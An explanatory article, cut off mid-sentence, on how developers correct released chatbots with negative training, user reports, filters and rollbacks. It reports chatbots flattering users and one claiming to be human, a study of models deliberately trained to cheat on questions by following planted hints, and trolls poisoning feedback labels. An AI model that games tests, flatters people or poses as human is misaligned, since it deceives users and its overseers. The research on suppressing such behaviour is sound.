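# Correcting chatbots with negative training and user reports

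## What does it mean to correct a chatbot after release?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language, and most new ones run on a language model, a large statistical model of text. After release, a chatbot can turn out to have *unwanted behaviours*, which are recurring kinds of output that the developer or users do not want, such as insults, flattery, a verbal tic or dangerous advice. Developers learn about these partly from *user reports*, which are deliberate signals such as a thumbs-down or a completed report form. A *flagged response* is a single output that a user, an employee or an automatic checker has marked as bad. To correct such behaviour, the developer can use *negative training*, which here means any training that lowers the probability of flagged responses.

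Older chatbots allowed a simpler repair, because someone could find a scripted response and delete it. In February 2026, customers of Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, complained about its assistant, Olive. After one customer gave a date of birth, Olive rambled about a mother born in the same year, according to a BBC report that Capital Business carried as *'Obnoxious' AI chatbot talked about its mother, customers say* (2026). Woolworths said that a team member had written the birthday responses several years earlier and that it had "recently removed this particular scripting". That fully corrected the birthday responses, but the company's statement covers only those, and the scripting may not explain every complaint. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) also quotes an X user who wrote that Olive "kept claiming to be a real person"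 when the user's mother contacted it.

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and computes every reply from all of them. It doesn't store its replies as text, so if it starts to mention a mother, an engineer can't open a file and delete the sentence.

### How a language model produces a response

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one (RLHF Book, *Course Prereqs*). The program usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is finished.

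Probabilities for single tokens also give a probability for a whole response. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response. The factorisation in the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, applied to a reply, is then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a reply has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of the whole reply is their product, 0.036, so the model would give exactly this reply to the same prompt about once in 28 attempts. Halving the probability of the second token would halve the probability of the whole reply.

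Because the program samples its tokens, the same prompt may produce an unwanted behaviour today and not tomorrow, so a developer who tries the prompt once and sees a harmless answer has learned little. Any particular long reply is also very unlikely. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has an overall probability of about seven in ten billion. The exact text that a user flagged will almost certainly never appear again, even without a correction. Lowering its probability is therefore useful only if this also lowers the probability of similar replies to prompts that nobody has reported. This can happen because the same parameters produce all of these replies, but they also produce the replies that the developer wants to keep, including those in which the word "mother" is appropriate.

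### The stages of training

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told WFAE (2023) that for Microsoft's Bing chatbot this text probably included unfiltered conversations from forums such as Reddit and 4chan. Because predicting such text is a different goal from answering helpfully, developers use later stages to make the model's answers more helpful.

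The first is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of those answers more probable. The model doesn't have to generate any responses at this stage. A bad response becomes less probable only indirectly, as other responses become more probable.

Reinforcement learning works on the model's own output. The model generates responses to a prompt, some procedure scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Training on responses that the current model has just generated is *on-policy training*, as opposed to training on stored ones. Since people cannot score millions of responses by hand, developers usually train a second model to do it. This *reward model* learns from pairs in which a person has preferred one response, y_w, to another, y_l. The usual rule,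 which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives in its account of the standard procedure, turns the difference between two scores R into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

Here σ is the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

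A reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, and a chatbot that pursues its scores without limit can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before the correction, the *reference model*, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. Training then maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β × KL(current model, reference model)

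KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the current model's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the current model gives a response and the probability that the reference model gives it. The factor β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty, with β either fixed or adjusted during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value. In a correction, the penalty protects the model's other abilities, but it also makes the unwanted behaviour harder to remove, because the reference model still has that behaviour.

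Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI combined the stages in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, and hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. They started from GPT-3 and called the resulting model InstructGPT. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Human feedback can evidently change a model's behaviour on a large scale, though unevenly. However, a complaint about one habit of a finished product is narrower training material than these broad preferences, which were gathered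 before release.

### From complaint to new release

The correction loop begins with a chatbot's reply. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a business plan, and it praises a plan that clearly loses money. The user presses thumbs-down, which is a user report. Another user doesn't report the reply but asks the question again more sternly. Dissatisfaction that a developer infers from what a user does next is called *implicit feedback*.

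The next step is triage, in which staff or software must decide whether the response was really bad, whether it belongs to a pattern, and where it came from. The source is easy to overlook, but it matters because training the language model won't remove words that come from a script, as Olive's did. The words may also come from an instruction the developer placed before the conversation, or from a document the chatbot retrieved.

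If the cause does lie in the model, the developer trains it further on data made from the flagged responses. A flagged response may serve as the rejected half of a preference pair or as an example that the loss function penalises directly. Alternatively, somebody may write a better answer to the prompt that produced it.

The candidate model then has to pass tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's sequence. Automatic evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experts talk with the model, and safety evaluations check its behavior, including its answers on suicide and health. Finally, a small share of users receives the new model in an A/B test, and the company compares their ratings and usage with other users'. The tests need to be this broad because a correction can damage something that nobody complained about.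 Ouyang and colleagues found that their model got worse at several standard language tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

After release the loop starts again, since the new model produces new outputs. The process is slow, so a user who reports a bad answer cannot expect a retrained model the next day. By May 2025, OpenAI had issued five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Each update combined many smaller adjustments that the company had first tested individually.

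### Filters, instructions and rollbacks

Developers who need a faster remedy can change what surrounds the model, or exchange the model for an older one.

Companies have taken many such emergency measures with public chatbots. Verdict lists Meta's BlenderBot 3, unveiled in August 2022, among the bots that went wrong in public. WFAE reported that in February 2023, after a series of disturbing conversations, Microsoft's Bing chatbot responded to many questions by politely declining to continue. The parcel company DPD switched off part of its chatbot in January 2024 after it swore at customers; Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported that it had "gone off the rails" at a customer's prompting. When Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts in July 2025, many of them later disappeared, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*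 (2025). Removing posts does not change the model that produced them. Companies use similar emergency measures on today's large assistants, and also retrain the models.

An output filter is a separate program that inspects a response and blocks or replaces it. A simple version forbids certain words while the model is generating, a method that Ouyang and colleagues list among the alternatives to their own. The filter doesn't change the model's parameters or the scores the model computes. A filter on the word "mother" would block Olive's anecdotes and every useful reply about a Mother's Day delivery, but it would let through a story about an aunt.

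A system-prompt instruction is text that the developer places before the user's first message. It changes x in the formula above but leaves the parameters the same. The probabilities of the responses change, sometimes a great deal, and return exactly to their old values when the instruction is removed. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a command that removes the instruction banning goblin metaphors, for users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex who want to lift the ban. A long conversation or a contrary request from the user may also outweigh an instruction.

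A rollback does change the parameters, because the developer replaces the current model with an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter users, having first changed the system prompt as a temporary measure. A rollback also removes any improvements in the withdrawn version. The earlier model may have a milder form of the same fault, and the data and reward signals that produced the behaviour will remain for the next round of training unless somebody finds and changes them.

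Only training changes the model's parameters in response to the complaint, so only training could remove the tendency itself. It is also the hardest measure to check, because nobody can confirm the change by reading billions of parameters, as a developer could by reading a script or an instruction.

### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

Developers and journalists often say a company has "fixed" a chatbot's behaviour. This can mean at least four different results, and each needs its own test.

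| Outcome | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The behaviour appears less often. Nothing follows about what remains inside the model. | Sample many responses to the same kind of prompt before and after the correction, and compare the rates. |
| Displacement | The behaviour becomes rarer where training penalised it, while it or a substitute appears elsewhere. | Measure the rate on prompts unlike those in the training data, and look for related faults as well as the original one. |
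| Relapse | A suppressed behaviour returns after further training. | Train the corrected model further, on unrelated data too, and repeat the first measurement at intervals. |
| Removal | Suppression holds in new situations and after further training, because the model no longer has the tendency. | Run all three tests. One clear failure rules removal out; passing them supports it without proving it. |

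In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour. One of these cheats by following planted hints. When a multiple-choice question includes a hint that names a wrong option, such as a remark that a senior researcher has endorsed answer E, the model tends to choose that option. Its exploit rate is the share of questions that it answers correctly without the hint but switches to the hinted wrong option when the hint is added. Training the openly available model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers to hinted questions then lowered it to 5.9%.

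That result shows strong suppression, but a low exploit rate can still be misleading. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues tried a method that directly lowers the probability of the cheating responses while training on normal answers to questions without hints. The exploit rate fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest of any method they tried on that model. But accuracy on hinted questions was then only 0.7%, so the model rarely gave either the planted answer or the right one. For this reason, they score every method on preserved ability as well as on suppression and durability.

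To test whether the correction lasts, the researchers train the corrected model further in two ways. One uses the data that originally produced the cheating. The other uses up to 6,000 worked examples of ordinary reasoning, with new measurements along the way. Cheating that returns after the ordinary examples is more telling, because they are not meant to teach it. A return after the original data is harder to interpret, because that data would be expected to teach some cheating again even if the correction had removed the tendency entirely. The useful comparison is with how fast an untouched model learns to cheat from the same data.

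Their three criteria do not include displacement, the outcome a company is most likely to overlook, because after a complaint it will naturally test the situation the complaint described. A chatbot that no longer praises bad business plans may still praise bad poems, or it may have stopped praising openly but become reluctant to mention faults.

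## How does a user's complaint become training data?

A developer who receives a thumbs-down learns only that one user disliked one response, not what was wrong with it, whether other users would agree, or what the chatbot should have written instead. Training requires at least some of this information, which the developer has to get from the user, paid workers or another model.

### Buttons, forms and conversation logs

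Every reply from Meta's BlenderBot 3, which was open to adults in the United States, had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. As Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe in *BlenderBot 3*, a thumbs-down opened a short form with five options: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and "other". The bot then apologised with a stock sentence and sometimes asked what it could have done better. A complaint could therefore supply a label, a category and a written criticism, or only the label if the user closed the form at once. Meta planned to train on this material in large batches, so the bot didn't learn from a complaint during the conversation.

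A few days after the launch, Meta AI (2022) reported that 25% of participants had given feedback, on 260,000 bot messages. Users had flagged 0.11% of responses as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic. If these percentages refer to the 260,000 messages, users flagged only about 290 as inappropriate, which is little material for correcting any particular kind of insult. The collection later grew, and ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* announced the release of over 353,000 conversations with more than 155,000 pieces of feedback, both good and bad.

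Users give implicit feedback without doing anything extra, because the developer looks for it in the conversation log. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts this feedback into praise and four kinds of dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, says that the answer is wrong, says so and supplies the correction, or asks for missing information. The paper uses two public collections of logs. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare anonymous models, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations.

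Finding such remarks automatically is difficult. Liu and colleagues first labelled 109 conversations by hand. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then gave the same task to a language model, GPT-4o-mini. In fully labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback. A developer who relies on this kind of extraction will miss most complaints and collect some messages that are not complaints.

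Estimates of how common implicit feedback is vary widely. In the longer conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled, more than half of the later user messages contained some. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the WildFeedback dataset, where feedback was found in about 39,000 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or under 4%. Part of the gap probably comes from short conversations, in which the user leaves after the first answer, and part from missed feedback.

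### Filtering a complaint

The user whose loss-making business plan the chatbot praised might reply, "You ignored the rent, which is higher than my revenue." The developer first has to decide whether a correction would help anyone else. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted critical feedback from real conversations and had a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, separate personal wishes from objections that would improve the answer for anyone. In one of their examples of a personal wish, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan.

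The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to all users. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications and found 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect. The annotator lacked the expertise to assess the rest. The complaint about the rent would pass this filter. A request to make the same answer shorter would probably fail, but a developer could still use it to personalise her later answers.

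The developer also has to find out which part of the system went wrong. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected this information in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* for chatbots that search the internet before they answer. Paid crowdworkers rated every reply. If a reply was bad, they marked the cause as a poor search query, poor use of the search results or something else, and then supplied a better query, selected the relevant passage or wrote a better answer. In the training data from the first round, they found fault with 48% of 38,523 replies. They traced about two thirds of the faulty replies to the query or to the use of the results, so a developer who treated all the faulty replies as badly worded answers would mostly have trained the wrong step.

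### Four forms of the same complaint

Once a complaint has passed these checks, the simplest way to store it is as a bad-response label, which consists of the prompt, the flagged response and the mark "bad". Xu and colleagues used such labels to train a model called DIRECTOR, which has two outputs. One predicts the next token, and the other estimates whether each possible token belongs to a good response. DIRECTOR combines the two to choose each token. Bad responses train only the second output, so the model doesn't learn to imitate them.

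A preference pair needs more work, because somebody has to write the answer that the chatbot should have given. In the example, that answer might be a short calculation showing that the business loses money every month. The corrected answer becomes the preferred response y_w, and the flagged praise becomes the rejected response y_l. The pair gives the chatbot an answer to imitate as well as one to avoid. But if the corrected answer is also shorter and colder than the flagged one, the chatbot may learn to be brief and cold as well as honest about the rent. The developer can also use the corrected answer alone, for supervised fine-tuning.

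The complaint can instead become an example for a reward model. Xu and colleagues trained a small one, with 311 million parameters, to predict whether a user would find a single response satisfactory, whereas the standard reward model described earlier learns from pairs. They used it to pick which of the chatbot's candidate replies to show the user and, separately, fine-tuned the chatbot on its highest-scoring candidates. A complaint about one business plan can influence answers to unreported prompts through the reward model, and so can the reward model's mistakes.

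Finally, the developer can use her words as a critique. A language model receives the original question, the flagged answer and the objection, and writes a revised answer. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot to give such revised answers in response to the original questions alone. The chatbot should learn to check the rent without a reminder. The relevance filter is especially important here, because if the vegan user's remark passed it, the same procedure would teach the chatbot to give vegan recipes to people who had asked only for pasta.

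Shuster and colleagues summarise how several kinds of feedback performed on two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each with about three billion parameters. The figures are the share of replies that human evaluators rated as good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written criticism, which the chatbot learns to predict | 37.0% | 51.3% |
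| Good/bad labels, used to rank candidate replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good/bad labels, used with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected answers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the search steps | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the search steps and good/bad labels, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

All of the methods helped, and knowing where the error occurred helped more than having a corrected final answer. Simple labels did better than corrected answers on SeeKeR and worse on BlenderBot 2, so a thumbs-down isn't always worse than a rewritten reply. But the conditions were favourable because the crowdworkers, unlike users of a public chatbot, were paid to judge every reply and explain what was wrong.

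### Is real users' feedback good enough to train on?

Liu and colleagues tested feedback from ordinary users and got mixed results. They took conversations in which a user had expressed dissatisfaction and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for the criticised answer. It wrote one after seeing only the original question, and the other after also seeing the criticised answer and the user's objection. They then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 examples of one kind or the other. Using two models and two sources of logs gave them four comparisons on each benchmark.

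On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, the answers written with feedback were better training data than those written without it in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, they were worse in all four. The largest gap was for Mistral trained on WildChat, which scored 31.8 with feedback and 51.7 without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess what users have left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

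They also tried labeling responses simply as good or bad, using a method called KTO that doesn't need pairs. This improved Mistral in most settings, but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat. The positive labels may have been partly responsible. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and the researchers found users praising the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. Training on users' approval can also encourage flattery.

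Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is better than such results suggest, and that the usual way of measuring improvement hides its value. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and had another model write four faulty versions of each. Every version contained one error of a different kind, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential step. This gave 2,000 answers with known errors, to which they added 1,000 cases with feedback from real users. A large model, Gemini-3-Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised each answer once with the feedback and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint.

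On the real cases, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. On the planted errors, the small model succeeded in 49% of cases without feedback, in about 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, and in about 81% when told how to fix it. A real thumbs-down probably helps less than the 60% figure suggests, because the complaints in this experiment were always justified.

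The researchers then asked Gemini-3.1-Pro which of the two revisions was better overall, this time showing it the conversation but not the user's complaint. On the real cases, it preferred the revision written without feedback more often for both models. Some of these preferences could be reasonable, because an unaided revision may fix the problem and improve other things. The researchers therefore looked only at cases in which the revision with feedback had resolved the issue and the other had not. The judge still chose the resolved answer in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In a separate test on planted errors, a model was 72% accurate when judging errors it couldn't repair without help, compared with 88% for errors it could. A developer who uses such a judge to screen training data could therefore throw out the corrections the model needs most.

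The 89% and 70% depend on an automatic check of whether a revision resolved the issue. Human annotators reviewed a sample of its verdicts. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real cases, which is weak agreement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give these values as validation of the automatic check, so they presumably measure agreement between people and the model rather than between two people. The check is also somewhat circular for the real cases. The test is whether a revision did what the user wanted, and a model that has read the request has an obvious advantage. Passing it doesn't establish that the user was right, and the researchers call the check only an approximation for these cases. The results on planted errors are much firmer, but the feedback in them came from a model imitating a user.

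The two papers also test different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and trained no model, although they expect their findings to hold in training. Liu and colleagues did train models, but they didn't filter out personal wishes, which made up about half of the feedback in the later paper. They also used GPT-4 to score the trained models, so their results may suffer from the bias that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe. That bias could be worse on the harder questions of WildBench, where a judge is more likely to miss an error, but it seems unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. A well-founded complaint clearly helps to repair the answer it refers to. It is still unclear whether thousands of complaints from ordinary logs make a better chatbot, and an experiment that filtered the feedback first and had people judge the results would do much to resolve this.

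### Why people give poor feedback

Much of the noise comes from how people react to bad answers. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex tasks such as coding and research. The most common first reaction to a bad answer was to repeat or rephrase the request. One participant said, "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it". Others started a new conversation, tried a different chatbot or did the work themselves. Several of the less experienced participants hadn't known they could give feedback.

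The researchers group the obstacles into four barriers. The first is a loss of common ground, in which the chatbot drifts from the original goal and the user gives up on restoring it. The second is verifiability. Checking an answer takes effort, so people skim it and may miss an error they would otherwise report. The third is communication, which fails when users can tell that something is wrong but can't explain what, and the chatbot doesn't ask. The fourth is informativeness. Users write "try again" or "that's not right" and leave out the details needed for a correction.

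These habits affect what reaches the training set. When someone abandons a conversation, the log contains no objection and may look exactly like a satisfied user's. A rephrased request is easier to detect but shows little about what was wrong with the first answer. Complaints that contain a usable correction will tend to come from people who knew the right answer and had the patience to type it.

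Better interface design may help. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface in which users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel where the model asked what they meant. In a second study, 20 people each completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and one with ChatGPT, and they gave better and more frequent feedback with FeedbackGPT. But they had agreed to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, which takes much more patience than users described in the interviews.

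### Malicious and mistaken reporters

Some users give bad feedback on purpose. Meta's researchers had this in mind when they released BlenderBot 3, because people had deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay offensive language in 2016. BlenderBot 3 soon produced offensive replies also. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of fundamental AI research, called the replies "painful" to see but defended public demonstrations as a way to build more robust systems (Fortune, 2022).

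Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, examined a sample of users' messages to the bot. Crowdworkers rated 31% of the messages as poor in quality, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. To test how such users could affect training, the researchers trained a classifier to tell safe from unsafe messages, using 200 examples with about ten from each simulated user. It misclassified 4% of new messages when all the users were honest "helpers", and 31% when half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

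Their most effective defence against these trolls starts by dividing the data into parts. The researchers check the users' labels in each part against the predictions of a classifier trained on the other parts. They discard everything from users who disagree with the predictions too often. From the remaining users, they discard only the examples on which label and prediction disagree. This reduced the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% when they judged each example separately. Knowing exactly which labels were wrong would have reduced it to 8%. For careless users who labelled at random, the same method halved the error rate from 16% to 8%.

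The two-step filter failed against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who write only subtly unsafe messages and mark all of them as safe. The error rate was 21% with ordinary training and 28% with the filter. None of the other methods improved on ordinary training either.

The defence can also remove honest feedback, because it treats disagreement with the classifier as a sign of bad faith. When all users were honest, it removed some correct labels and raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. The harm could be greater for a modern chatbot, where feedback is most valuable when a user has noticed a mistake by the model. A filter that relies on the model's own output will tend to remove an expert's report of an obscure medical error along with a troll's false report, because both contradict the model. A developer could also consider the reporter's history or send disputed cases to specialists.

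### Rules on reporting and retraining

Some companies have to collect complaints. Google's Play store policy on AI-generated content, announced in October 2023, requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Under the policy, developers should use these reports to inform filtering and moderation. They don't have to retrain a model, and many couldn't, because they rent access to a model that another company controls.

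China came close to a strict duty to retrain in April 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI. If a provider discovered prohibited output or a user reported it, the provider would have had to filter it and, within three months, take steps such as further training to prevent the model from generating it again. This requirement would have been very hard to meet, because training can make a kind of response rarer but can hardly guarantee that it will never recur.

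The final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, dropped the three-month deadline. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report the matter to the authorities. The text still mentions retraining, but only as an example of a corrective measure, which seems to leave room for others. Article 15 requires providers to set up a convenient channel for complaints, publish their procedure and response times, and tell people the outcome, but it does not entitle a user who complains to have the model retrained.

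## How do training methods penalise a flagged response?

When a developer fine-tunes a model on a good answer y to a prompt x, training lowers a number called the loss, here −log P(y | x), which falls as the answer becomes more probable. The training program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. To penalise a flagged response, the program can compute the loss on that response and step in the direction that raises it. This makes the response rarer but can also badly damage the model, and many later methods limit the step or specify what should replace the bad response.

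### Reversing the gradient

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, tried the backward step on small chatbots built from recurrent networks, an older design than that of current language models. They define a criterion c(x, y) that equals 1 when response y to prompt x is bad and 0 otherwise, and they minimise its average over the model's own responses. The gradient of this average is the average of

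c(x, y) × ∇ log P(y | x)

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Acceptable responses have c = 0 and drop out. For each bad response, the program makes one update that lowers its log-probability and another that raises the log-probability of an ordinary reply from the original training data:

θ ← θ − α ∇ log P(y_bad | x_bad)

θ ← θ + α λ ∇ log P(y_good | x_good)

Here θ is the model's parameters, α is the step size, and λ, which was 0.1 or 1 in the experiments, is the weight of the ordinary training. He and Glass added the second update because preliminary experiments showed that it was necessary to maintain the model's original performance.

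They tested the method on a list of 500 malicious responses, such as "i will kill you". For each response, an algorithm searched for a prompt that would make the model likely to produce it. They counted a hit if the model gave every word of the response a higher probability than it typically gave the words of real replies. For Switchboard, one of the three datasets, only the average over the response had to pass this threshold. The program then penalised the response until it no longer counted as a hit. It went through the list 20 times, with a new search each time. To see whether the effect would spread, they also tested a second list of 500 similar sentences that training never penalised.

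| | Ubuntu (technical support) | Switchboard (telephone calls) | OpenSubtitles (films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised sentences, before | 16.4% | 27.8% | 40.7% |
| Penalised sentences, after | 0% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| New sentences, before | 12.6% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| New sentences, after | 2% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| New sentences, after training that also penalised 2,000 paraphrases | 0% | 2.6% | 6% |

The penalty also affected sentences outside the training list, though these were often close variants. The training list included "you are stupid", and the test list included "you are so stupid". The paraphrases helped a lot on Switchboard, so a developer would probably do better to penalise many versions of an insult than only the one a user flagged. Because an algorithm searched for the worst prompts, the rates don't show how often ordinary users would have seen these sentences.

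He and Glass also measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. Training on the original list raised perplexity only from 59.5 to 60.4 on Ubuntu, but from 70.8 to 77.9 on OpenSubtitles.

In another experiment, the model was penalised for replies it gave too often, such as "I don't know". On Switchboard, the most frequent reply made up 37.4% of all replies before this training and 9.8% afterwards, close to the 10.0% in the human conversations. Evaluators who compared single replies preferred the new model's in 36.4% of cases and the old model's in 18.3%, and saw no difference in the rest. But the new replies were sometimes unrelated to the prompt.

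In both experiments, the model also learned to avoid common tokens that it needed. Many of the malicious sentences contained "you" and "are", so the model began avoiding these words in ordinary text. He and Glass exempted them from the penalty, so in "i hate you" they penalised only "hate". In the experiment on frequent replies, every penalised example ended with the same end-of-sentence token. The model learned to avoid it and wrote long, ungrammatical replies, including one about "a real valid deterrent crime crime". Reducing the penalty on this token to a tenth helped, but removing it made the replies extremely short.

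### Penalties on single tokens

The reversed gradient also has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. The loss can keep falling even after the response has become extremely unlikely. In the malicious-response experiment, training on a sentence stopped only because the program checked whether the sentence still counted as a hit.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, used a loss that does have a lower limit. They wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When a standard model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short token sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For every token c that should become rarer, they add this term to the ordinary training loss:

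−α log(1 − p(c))

Here p(c) is the token's probability given the text so far, and α now sets the strength of the penalty. The term falls to zero as p(c) does.

Unlikelihood and the reversed gradient differ in how strongly they push down the token's score. With α = 1, differentiating the losses gives a push of 1 − p for the reversed gradient and p for unlikelihood, where p is the token's probability. At p = 0.9, these are 0.1 and 0.9; at p = 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.01. The reversed gradient therefore pushes hardest on tokens that are already very unlikely, where there is least to gain.

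Welleck and colleagues used a rule to choose which tokens to penalise, because a program can recognise repetition. In one version, the model writes a continuation and training penalises the tokens that belong to a repeated phrase. Fewer than 1,500 of these updates substantially reduced repetition.

A complaint usually concerns the meaning of a reply, which no such rule can detect. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Li, Roller and colleagues therefore penalised every token in about 110,000 labelled contradictions, while training normally on consistent replies. Before this training, the model gave contradictions an average perplexity of 12.5 and neutral replies 36.7, so it was more likely to produce contradictions. After it, the figures were 248.9 and 39.4. Given a neutral reply and a contradictory one, the model gave the neutral reply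 the lower perplexity in 78% of cases, up from 18%. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

In one example, a speaker has just said they dislike running. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 and lowered that of "I despise running" from 29.9 to 9.4, so the model evidently learned more than just avoiding the word "running". The gain was smaller in full conversations, where the model favoured the neutral reply in 70% of cases, up from 37%. These results cover only prepared sentences, and a chatbot that writes freely could still contradict itself in other words.

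Unlikelihood training specifies what should become rarer and leaves open what should replace it. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, compare each bad token with a likely alternative. They take the model's highest-scoring tokens other than the bad one, draw one of these at random according to its probability, and use the loss

log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alt))

where s_bad and s_alt are the two scores before softmax. The push on the bad token is σ(s_bad − s_alt), with σ the S-shaped function introduced earlier for reward models. If the bad token is two points ahead of the alternative, the push is 0.88, and if it is two points behind, 0.12. Training raises the alternative's score by the same amount as it lowers the bad token's.

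After one round of CRINGE training, the model writes new responses, a classifier labels them good or bad, and a second round trains the model on these as well. Adolphs and colleagues tested this on a chatbot with 400 million parameters that had learned from Reddit, where people often answer abuse with abuse. It initially gave safe replies to 59.4% of toxic prompts. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7%, one round of CRINGE to 94.5% and the repeated version to 99.9%, with no loss in how well its replies matched human ones in ordinary conversation. The 99.9% is probably slightly too high because the same classifier labelled the training examples and judged the results, although CRINGE also did better on a separate safety test.

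CRINGE's advantage over unlikelihood training almost disappeared on general feedback. Adolphs and colleagues trained a model on the good/bad labels from Xu and colleagues' search-chatbot conversations and measured its word overlap with good human replies. The score was 14.9 before training, 17.5 after unlikelihood training and 17.8 after CRINGE. CRINGE also relies on the model having a better alternative among its likely tokens. If the likely continuations are all insults, training may just replace one insult with another.

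### Comparing with a reference model

None of these losses contains a direct measure of how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. The standard reinforcement learning described earlier has one, the KL penalty, but it also requires a separate reward model and newly generated responses. Rafailov and colleagues combined the penalty with training on stored examples in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO. Each example is a preference pair, such as the corrected answer (y_w) and the flagged praise (y_l) for the loss-making business plan. For any response y, let

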